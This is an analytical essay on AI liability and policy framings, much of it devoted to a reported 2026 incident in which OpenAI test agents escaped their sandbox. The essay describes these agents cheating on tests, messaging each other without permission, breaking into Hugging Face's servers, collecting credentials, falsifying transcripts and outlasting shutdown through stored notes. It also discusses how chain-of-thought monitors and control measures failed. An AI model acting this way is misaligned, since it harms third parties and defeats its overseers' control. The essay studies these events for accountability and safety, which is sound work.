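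Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

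The tribunal reached this result without any information about how the chatbot worked. However, its decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt also made a claim only against the airline, so the tribunal did not consider whether any supplier of the software shared the blame.

### Providers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Both a spam filter and an overnight coding agent fit this definition. The Act places its duties mainly on providers, who develop a system and offer it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. In the payments company example, the firm that sells the coding agent is a provider and the payments company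 is a deployer.

Their duties depend mostly on the system's purpose. The Act bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, including software that sorts job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets credit. The provider of a high-risk system has to assess its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer has to follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, and stop using it if it seems dangerous. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

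In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against classing whole fields as high-risk. An insurer might use AI to reject claims or just to read scanned forms, and the risks of these two uses differ far more than the risks of insurance and hiring do. The EU AI Act partly avoids this problem by exempting many systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise rules that only distinguish fully automated decisions from all others. Under such rules, a company whose software refers doubtful cases to a person might face the same burden as one with no human oversight, and so would have less reason to pay for oversight.

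### When an agent does something nobody asked for

*Moffatt* gives part of the answer for an agent that does something nobody asked for. Air Canada had not told its chatbot to promise late refunds, but it had to pay anyway. A court that followed this reasoning would probably treat the payments company's faulty overnight update as the company's own mistake. But Moffatt was a customer who had relied on a statement from a company that owed him care. If the agent had instead broken into a stranger's network to look for a password, the stranger would not have relied on anything the company said, and would normally have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care. The company could reply that nobody had foreseen the break-in, but that argument gets weaker each time a similar incident becomes public.

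The AI Act leaves a different gap, because a general coding agent is not on its high-risk list. The payments company would therefore probably have no duty under the Act to have someone supervise the agent at night. The developer of the underlying model may have had to assess the danger of losing control of it, but the penalty for failing to do so is a fine, and the Act itself gives victims no compensation. A revised EU directive on product liability, which covers new software products from December 2026, lets people claim for defects without proving fault. But it compensates only individuals, so it would not help a company whose network an agent had broken into.

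Neither rule treats the agent as the responsible party. The rules are much less clear about how the developer and the operator should share the cost, or what reasonable care means when neither can predict everything the agent will do. The tool framing doesn't settle these questions either, because it implies that people are responsible but not which people.

### Institutions for a cultural technology

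Farrell and colleagues look to the institutions that people built around earlier cultural and social technologies. These include editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission for markets. People inside and outside the trades worked over long periods to establish these institutions, with mixed success, and had to keep revising them.

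Such institutions often address problems that a technology's users can't see. A share price doesn't show whether a company has falsified its accounts, so securities law requires audits. Depositors can't easily tell whether their bank is sound, and deposit insurance removes most of their reason to rush to withdraw their money. The same reasoning could apply when officials use a language model to summarise public comments. Readers of the summary can't see which comments it left out, so a law could require the officials to publish the originals and have someone check a sample of the omitted ones.

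Applying existing libel law to chatbots has drawbacks. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Eugene Volokh expects that once courts allow any claims over what a program writes, many more will follow, sound or not. A developer might respond by blocking all answers about living people, including true ones. But if courts allowed no claims at all, someone whom a chatbot falsely described as a criminal would have no remedy against the developer.

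The framing also draws attention to who profits from other people's writing. Publishers can't bargain over their work if they don't know whether a company has used it. California requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and the AI company xAI has sued to block the law. The Knight Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists a statement urging a federal appeals court to reject the challenge. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position from the normal technology framing. They consider many existing deals between AI companies and news organisations exploitative because publishers can't bargain collectively. They suggest compulsory negotiation under a regulator, and a tax on AI companies to fund journalism and the arts.

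New institutions have sometimes come only after serious harm. The United States created federal deposit insurance in 1933 and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, after thousands of banks had failed. Farrell and colleagues make a good case that AI will need new institutions, but they do not say which ones should come first or how to build them before the harm occurs.

### Policy under uncertainty

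Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever agree about catastrophic risks from AI, and they reject using probabilities to settle the matter. Car insurers can estimate the chance of a crash from records of past crashes. Forecasters have no comparable record of AI disasters, so they rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which a system does enormous harm against the intentions of its developers and users, a "speculative" risk. It illustrates the term with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Research might likewise show that there was never any danger of catastrophic misalignment. The AI Futures Project objects to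 giving such risks a low priority, and the asteroid example partly supports its objection. If preparing for an impact took longer than measuring the orbit, a sensible government would start preparing before the measurements were complete.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI. Very little is known, for example, about how criminals use it, and the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it mainly contains incidents that journalists found interesting. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend funding research, requiring companies to report failures, and protecting whistleblowers and independent researchers.

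"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience for the risks that remain. It rejects precaution as a general approach because people cannot identify most of AI's risks before using it. It sees some value in liability, but it is often hard to prove what caused a harm, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. Most of the resilience measures it lists, including early warning systems, technical expertise in government and a healthy free press, would help whatever AI turns out to be.

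"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that some of its other proposed measures, such as encouraging open-weight models, would make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers inside the model so that anyone can run a copy. The paper recommends pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. It opposes non-proliferation, which tries to limit how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models.

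### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a new model is very good at finding unknown flaws in software, and a criminal wants to lock a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom. He plans to have the model write an email that tricks a clerk into revealing her password, and then find a flaw in the records system.

Under non-proliferation, the government would license the model to a few approved companies and forbid anyone to publish a similar one. If this works, the criminal never gets the model. A developer could instead release the model but train it to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a poor defence because the criminal's email looks like ordinary marketing. The harm comes from the rest of his plan, which isn't included in his request to the model.

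Under a policy of resilience, a criminal may still get an AI model, but the hospital he targets can withstand the attack. A filter may catch his phishing email. If it doesn't, the password he steals from a clerk opens only the records she needs, the software company has already used AI to find and fix the flaw he would exploit, and the staff can restore everything from a backup. These defences also work against criminals who don't use AI.

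Kapoor and Narayanan defend this approach in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), their reply to Thompson. When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies improved their products, released fixes faster and paid people to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until it fails, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. They admit that the change was painful and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

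Fuzzers are an imperfect comparison, however. A fuzzer finds crashes, but an attacker still needs skill to turn a crash into a break-in. An AI agent may be able to find the flaw and also exploit it. Someone still has to fix a flaw after it is found, and a hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff may take months to install an update.

How long the hospital remains exposed depends on when attackers get the model and how quickly the hospital makes repairs. Suppose defenders can use the model starting today, and restrictions keep it from attackers for four months.

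| Time needed for repairs | Exposure without restrictions | Exposure with a four-month restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | None |

In their essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions can gain only a few months, because open-weight models are close behind the leading ones. If they are right, faster repairs protect the slow hospital more than the restriction does. But the restriction still helps, and in this example the hospital needs both to reduce its exposure to zero. That assumes its defenders can use the model during the four months. If only a few large companies can, a small hospital may not start its repairs until the criminals have the model too, in which case it gains nothing from the delay.

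Kapoor and Narayanan accept a mild version of this combination. They think testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. An article in Lawfare similarly recommended using systems that find new flaws to repair software before hackers can get those systems.

Non-proliferation works only if governments can keep capable models scarce. If someone steals a model or finds a cheap way to train one, criminals will get it, and hospitals that relied on the restriction will have done little to prepare. Even if nobody does, many products will depend on the same few models, so attackers can exploit a weakness in one model across every product that uses it. Worms spread in a similar way in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

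Resilience works only if defenders can keep up and society can recover from the attacks that succeed. If a model finds security flaws much faster than hospitals can fix them, wide access to it lets criminals exploit those flaws first. The policy could fail even more seriously if the model itself pursued harmful goals, because nobody could recall the copies people had downloaded.

### What counts as extraordinary?

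Thompson argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" rules, including bans on selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order. They think an intervention needs stronger justification if it has more of these features.

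They also fear that restrictions would keep growing. Nuclear non-proliferation required a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military action, even though bombs need enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. The techniques for building AI, by contrast, are widely known. They consider American limits on chip exports modest, but think these limits do little to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach while open-weight models are available. A government that wanted to keep AI scarce might have to ban those models, and then require approval for every release.

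They cite past restrictions on encryption as a warning. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is politically difficult. Congress has to fund it and many agencies have to work together, which the American government often does badly, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order. This is a serious problem for their position, because if the government can't help thousands of hospitals improve their defences, a restriction that gains four months may be the best protection those hospitals get.

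### Slowing the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the development of the most capable models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Unless governments can act much faster, AI development has to slow down for them to keep up.

Amodei made the proposal in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for it. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them together, which might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation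 for this, so it is best read as a warning from someone with inside knowledge and a large stake in the industry.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. He also supports limits on chip exports to China and better protection against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The plan includes this degree of non-proliferation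 because a slowdown could fail if a rival used it to catch up.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation requiring evaluators inside companies, risk assessments, testing, audits, pacing and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, but he rejected a complete pause as neither possible nor desirable. Under the speed limit, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

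Suppose a company needs 90 days to build each model with the help of the previous one. Without a wait, it could build about four generations a year. A 90-day wait would reduce this to two, but a 14-day wait would reduce it only to about three and a half. The real effect could be smaller, because the company could use an older model to start work on the next one while it waited.

The speed limit is only partly extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria. It is precautionary, since the catastrophe Amodei fears has not happened, but he wants a legislature to pass it. The objection about punishing the wrong people is also much weaker. Unlike a ban on selling a model, which responds to possible misuse by strangers, a speed limit restricts a company because its own agents might do the harm.

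If AI turns out to be a normal technology, the main harm from slowing it down is that its benefits arrive later. Amodei illustrates this harm with his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi worries instead that the plan may be too weak. He thinks a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously, and says that companies have not given the evaluators all the access they promised. But he agrees with Amodei that complying with new AI laws should not protect companies from ordinary liability.

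### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025 several researchers from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future at a workshop, but found surprisingly few. That November Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the two people who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and three of those who wrote *AI 2027*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft.

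The statement has 11 points of agreement. The first two depend on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Its authors agree that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it would not be one if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect this to happen, because they think building it would require long experience in the real world. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleague Thomas gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively.

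Some of the shared forecasts already look too cautious. One is that AI will be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make that doubtful, even though people chose the problems. The forecast that agents could be too unreliable to book a flight to Paris in 2029 may still be right.

Their agreement on policy has lasted better. They want developers to explain their safety measures publicly, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to employ people who understand the technology. They support legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not autonomously control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. Despite their disagreement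 about superintelligence, all five consider it dangerous for a company to make rapid advances in secret.

Elon Musk responded to Amodei's September essay by suggesting that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If a company withheld a model but kept using it to build the next one, outsiders would know even less about its progress. Evaluators inside the company would reduce that danger, and they would still be useful if progress turned out to be slow.

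Three of Amodei's proposals, for risk assessments, audits and inside evaluators, therefore fit the joint statement fairly well, but his proposed limits on the pace of development do not, because their value depends on whether self-improving AI is a serious danger. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, takes a similar approach to choosing policies. It proposes 20 options that performed well across five scenarios, including an arms race between the United States and China and successful international cooperation.

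The policies that depend least on the framing keep people and companies legally responsible, make failures public, test systems independently, and protect hospitals and other essential services. People who see AI as a tool and people who fear superintelligence both have reason to want failures reported, the first to learn which company was at fault and the second to learn that the failure happened. Farrell and colleagues' case for institutions that reveal what a technology hides also supports disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already requires developers of the most capable models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Broad support has not produced a similar federal law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that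 this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

Decisions about open-weight models still depend heavily on the framing. Narayanan and Kapoor think these models increase competition and help defenders, while someone who expects uncontrollable agents worries that nobody can recall the copies. A government can lift a ban later but cannot undo a release, which is a good argument for a short delay. The argument for a long delay is weaker, because defenders such as small hospitals would have to wait for tools that their attackers might already have.

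## What did the unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 show about the framings?

The attack on Hugging Face that Amodei gave as a reason for slowing AI development began during a routine test at OpenAI. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a security flaw and asks it to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found ways to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into another company's servers. This is the most prominent loss-of-control incident of 2026, a term for cases in which an AI agent acts outside the limits its operators set.

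### Two months of warnings

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the behaviour began on 12 May. An agent in training needed a file it couldn't get, and left a note on a shared internal service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. The later dates come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

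| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, and they advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy activity by agents brings down the shared service; staff repair it, which also wipes the board, and resume testing |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board |
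| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models involved, finding one last running copy on 29 July |

METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

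The apparent motive was to do well on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym that said an answer counted only if the agent had used the intended flaw to get it. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

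The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and copied four private collections of code and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers. Hugging Face later counted roughly 17,600 actions by the attackers, according to The New Indian Express' *Questions we aren't asking of AI* (2026). Hugging Face's alarms went off but ranked the intrusion too low for anyone to treat it as urgent.

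OpenAI learned of its part in the attack almost by accident. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attackers had taken any of OpenAI's data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials its agents had collected, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

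The outside investigation was narrow. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (beSpacific, 2026), which reproduces the beginning of METR's account, describes three outside investigators working at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), and they did not assess its safeguards or its response. They also had to allow for agents having falsified 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. The investigation supports the figures for the message board fairly well, but most of what anyone outside OpenAI knows about the company's own conduct comes from OpenAI.

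Other incidents soon came to light. OpenAI's agents had used an old wiki to communicate and attacked RubyGems, a public collection of software. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three in which Claude models broke into real organisations. One of the models had tried about 9,000 targets before it succeeded. In the same month, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly. The UK AI Security Institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing.

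Anthropic's figure amounts to one break-in for every 47,000 runs. At that rate, a million similar test runs would lead to about 21 break-ins. The rate probably depends a good deal on how well a company seals off its tests, so it is a poor guide to what agents would do elsewhere. But it shows that even a small chance per run can still lead to break-ins when a company runs agents in very large numbers.

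### Alignment or ordinary security?

OpenAI blames both its models and its precautions. It names four kinds of misalignment in the models: agents cheated, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. It found evidence of this in the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Over a training run that contributed to the main research model, agents probed systems outside their task and sent one another unauthorised messages more and more often. Training rewarded some of the probing, much as it might reward a coding model for deleting the tests it was failing.

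Many AI safety researchers regard the attack as a crisis for alignment. They expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning, making later incidents more frequent and more damaging. The behaviour of individual agents partly supports this view. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part. A weakness in the network can't explain this difference, because all of the agents could have exploited it.

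People who work in computer security mostly explain the Hugging Face breach differently. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were leaving their test environments. OpenAI already had software that monitored chains of thought, but didn't run it on these tests. The company says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

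Both claims need caution. OpenAI improved its monitoring partly by using what it had learned from this incident, so it is not surprising that the new version recognises it. A hundredfold reduction may also be less than it seems when agents can share what they find. Suppose that, without safeguards, 120 of 1,200 agents would attack infrastructure. The reduction would leave about one, but if that agent found a way out, it could post it for the other 1,199.

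OpenAI also objects that it had tested the sandbox, the sealed environment in which the agents worked, and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. This is a fair defence of the sandbox, but it doesn't explain why staff who found the message board on 27 June let the test continue.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* provides terms for describing both kinds of failure. The 2025 paper adapts an engineering method used for decades in industries where accidents can be deadly, and treats people and AI systems as parts of one control structure. To control something, a person needs information about what it is doing, a correct understanding of that information and some means of acting on it. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had the information and the means to stop the test. They seem to have lacked the understanding, since the company says its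 incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the messages even in July. There would have been less to understand if the agents had been better aligned, and better procedures would have required staff to stop the test even if they did not understand the messages.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's position

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published on 14 September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between the two communities. They agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they deny that companies can control AI agents just by applying 30-year-old security practices. "AI control", their term for security against a company's own agents, is an open research problem, and it will get harder as agents become more capable.

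Kapoor and Narayanan also consider the incidents primarily a security problem, and here they disagree with the safety community. In their view, safety researchers treat a rogue agent as inherently catastrophic because they assume it might go on to cause an endless list of harms. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather identify each risk and build defences against it. Hacking is an urgent risk because an agent can do all of it without help. An agent that set out to make a biological weapon would also need materials and a laboratory, so that risk would require different defences.

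This approach is sensible, but people can prepare specific defences only for harms they have thought of. OpenAI had tried to prevent agents from reaching the internet, but it had apparently not thought of hundreds of agents pooling their discoveries across separate tests. Limits on what an agent can access are useful against such surprises, provided that somebody keeps checking that the limits still work.

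Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the safety community that new technical measures and policies are urgent. They argue that the next dollar would do more good spent on control than on alignment, because companies have neglected existing control techniques. This is a good argument about present spending, but it applies less to spending in five years, when companies may have adopted the easy techniques and may face agents that are better at getting round them.

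They propose investing in research on controlling more capable agents, in turning existing research into tools that companies can use, and in changing organisations so that people use those tools. OpenAI's monitoring software shows why organisational change matters. The company had done the research and built the tool, but had not required anyone to run it on the tests where it was most needed.

They therefore want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. According to The Indian Express, this would include what agents do during development and testing, and a company that ignored basic safety rules would have to pay for the consequences, giving it a reason to invest in control. Such a rule would help a victim like Hugging Face, which had not relied on anything OpenAI told it about the agents.

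Kapoor and Narayanan also want standards for how AI companies organise themselves, and describe these as a key way to "pace the frontier", borrowing Amodei's phrase. Such a standard might contain a rule like one OpenAI has since adopted, which says that when a severe alert comes in, the staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the June alert might have ended the test, although somebody would still have had to classify it as severe. OpenAI can drop the rule whenever it likes, which is a reason to want a standard set outside the company. Unlike Amodei's speed limit, such a standard would mainly slow down companies that had not yet met it.

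### Do harms become visible while they are small?

Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, which holds that AI systems will show dangerous behaviour while they are still far from able to do serious harm, so society will have time to react. The agents in July were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was relatively small, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit the safety community with keeping up pressure on the companies.

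The events fit this fairly well. Nobody died, Hugging Face recovered, and within three months several official bodies were investigating. METR found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to avoid detection by people.

But incidents that come to light are a biased sample. If some agents hid their actions well, they would go undetected, and every known case would still involve a clumsy agent. Researchers could reduce this bias by reviewing runs that nobody had found suspicious, as Anthropic did with its 141,006 runs. This works only if the records are accurate, and in the OpenAI case agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

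It also matters who can see the warning. An OpenAI team could see the message board by late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, but the public heard of it only afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan's hypothesis is about society's chance to react, but here a few employees had that chance first, and the company did not take it. The hypothesis is therefore much more reassuring if companies must report such behaviour when they first see it.

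### What the authors say they got wrong

In their essay of 14 September, Kapoor and Narayanan list three mistakes in their original account. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, before deploying them widely. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to improve much faster at some tasks than at others, and therefore how quickly it could improve at cybersecurity.

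Of the three mistakes, the one about development and testing most weakens the framing as a description. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, after many slow steps. The research model harmed another company even though it had no customers, wasn't part of a product, and OpenAI never planned to release it. Slow diffusion can't protect anyone from a harm that occurs before diffusion starts. The mistake also affects the prescription, because laws that apply only when a company sells or deploys a system wouldn't cover this case. Extending liability to internal tests would fix that problem. The mistake doesn't affect the forecast of slow economic change.

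Kapoor and Narayanan expected companies to be careful, and they were wrong about at least one leading developer. They relied mainly on market forces to ensure this care, but customers don't see an internal test in which agents leave one another notes. The failure also weakens the descriptive claim that people and institutions keep AI under control, because it shows that they can have the means of control and not use them. If anything, it strengthens the prescription, because there is more reason to require easy precautions by law if companies neglect them.

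Jaggedness mainly concerns the prediction about capabilities, but it also helps to explain how Kapoor and Narayanan could be right about jobs and wrong about hacking. Uneven progress can cause harm before it transforms the economy. Suppose that a job needs ten skills, and that a model succeeds 99 per cent of the time at nine of them but only half the time at the tenth. It will complete the job about 46 per cent of the time, so the employer still needs a person. An attacker may need only one skill, and can often try again. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed is above 99 per cent.

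Kapoor and Narayanan do not conclude that people are losing control of AI. According to The Indian Express, their reasons are that the agents were still trying to complete tasks people gave them, that people could intervene, and that there is little evidence so far that agents have persistent goals of their own.

Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that these agents had no private ambitions, but the evidence on goals is a little less clear-cut. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One of them observed that it had "diverged" from its original assignment. On 19 July, agents running a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain access to an OpenAI system. This did not require any single agent to have a lasting goal, because the stored notes and files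 outlasted the agents that wrote them. A project can continue in this way for weeks without any human or machine having intended it to.

### Does "rogue" hide the managers?

Much of the argument since July has been about which words to use for the agents. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* describes a widely read article in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the story as the rise and fall of agent "civilisations". The policy analyst Peter Wildeford saw "a whole emergent AI society" in the messages. Many reporters and politicians called the agents rogue.

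Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer, Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that calling agents "misaligned" or "rogue" helps the company. They hold that a model's outputs do not reflect any intent or knowledge of its own. People at OpenAI set the goals, decided which safeguards to apply and chose when to stop. Nguyen and her colleagues count 64 days between the first warning on 26 May and the day OpenAI found the last model still running, and they list a management decision at each stage. Staff saw the message board and did not stop the work. They received an alert and advised that the test could go on. When they found that agents had taken over an internal system, they repaired it in two days and resumed testing.

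Nguyen and her co-authors prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held to account. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states are investigating the incident. Nguyen and her co-authors worry that if investigators begin by asking why the model behaved as it did, rather than who knew what on 27 June, OpenAI can much more easily present the attack as something new that nobody could have anticipated. They also find it telling that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

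Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, told The Indian Express that companies describe an AI system as autonomous and surprising after a spectacular failure, but as a mere tool that some customer misused after a routine one. She calls this "responsibility laundering". Her point should worry supporters of the tool framing, because it means that a company can avoid blame by calling its system a "tool" as easily as by calling it "rogue".

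English law once went through a similar change. Coroners' juries could declare an object that had killed someone a deodand, and its owner then forfeited it or its value. According to The New Indian Express, a jury declared a locomotive a deodand after a railway accident on Christmas Eve 1841 and valued it at £1,000. Parliament abolished the practice five years later and gave the families of the dead a right to sue the company, so courts no longer had to consider whether the locomotive was guilty. The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* is less confident that the law can make the same change now. It says existing law can deal with many mistakes by agents, but that harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control.

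Some critics of the word "rogue" claim more than the evidence supports. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, rightly complains that people repeated OpenAI's account before they knew the facts, but he also writes that the agents coordinated as instructed. According to OpenAI's report, the company had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate, but had not given the agents permission or tools to communicate between these tests. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't fully check it. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, avoid Higgins's mistake by rejecting the word while granting that the systems still pose risks.

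### Why describe the agents' goals at all?

METR thinks investigators would miss something important if they followed Nguyen and her co-authors strictly and described only what OpenAI's staff did. After the incident, The Decoder reported, METR urged AI companies to log such misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth, preferably with independent researchers. The investigations would centre on what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. METR put "motives" in quotation marks, and its proposal does not require agents to have feelings or conscious desires.

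The best evidence for METR's view comes from the first week of July. OpenAI's staff treated the trouble on their internal service as a security fault. They closed the weaknesses they had found, removed the agents' access and rebuilt the service, wiping the message board without realising what it was for. Within days the agents had built another one by a different method. This would have surprised someone who thought of the problem as a fault, but someone who knew that the agents were stuck on impossible tasks, were looking for help and had found it from one another would have expected them to try again.

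Describing agents in terms of goals also suggests different remedies. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping, and to train them to distrust instructions from other agents. An investigator who looked only at network settings and staff decisions would not think of either remedy. Knowing an agent's goal also helps people predict what it is unlikely to do. Agents that are trying to pass a test have no particular reason to destroy the servers they break into. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune in July, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

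Calling an agent "rogue" doesn't explain what it is trying to do, so nobody can use the label to predict its next step. The label also suggests that the agents had abandoned their assignment, when most were pursuing it far too hard. The writer Eryk Salvaggio similarly objects to "deceptive" and "scheming", which he thinks assume intentions that the behaviour may not establish. A more specific explanation, such as "the agents searched for the scoring rules because they expected to fail without them", avoids the problem because researchers can test it by changing the scoring rules and running the agents again.

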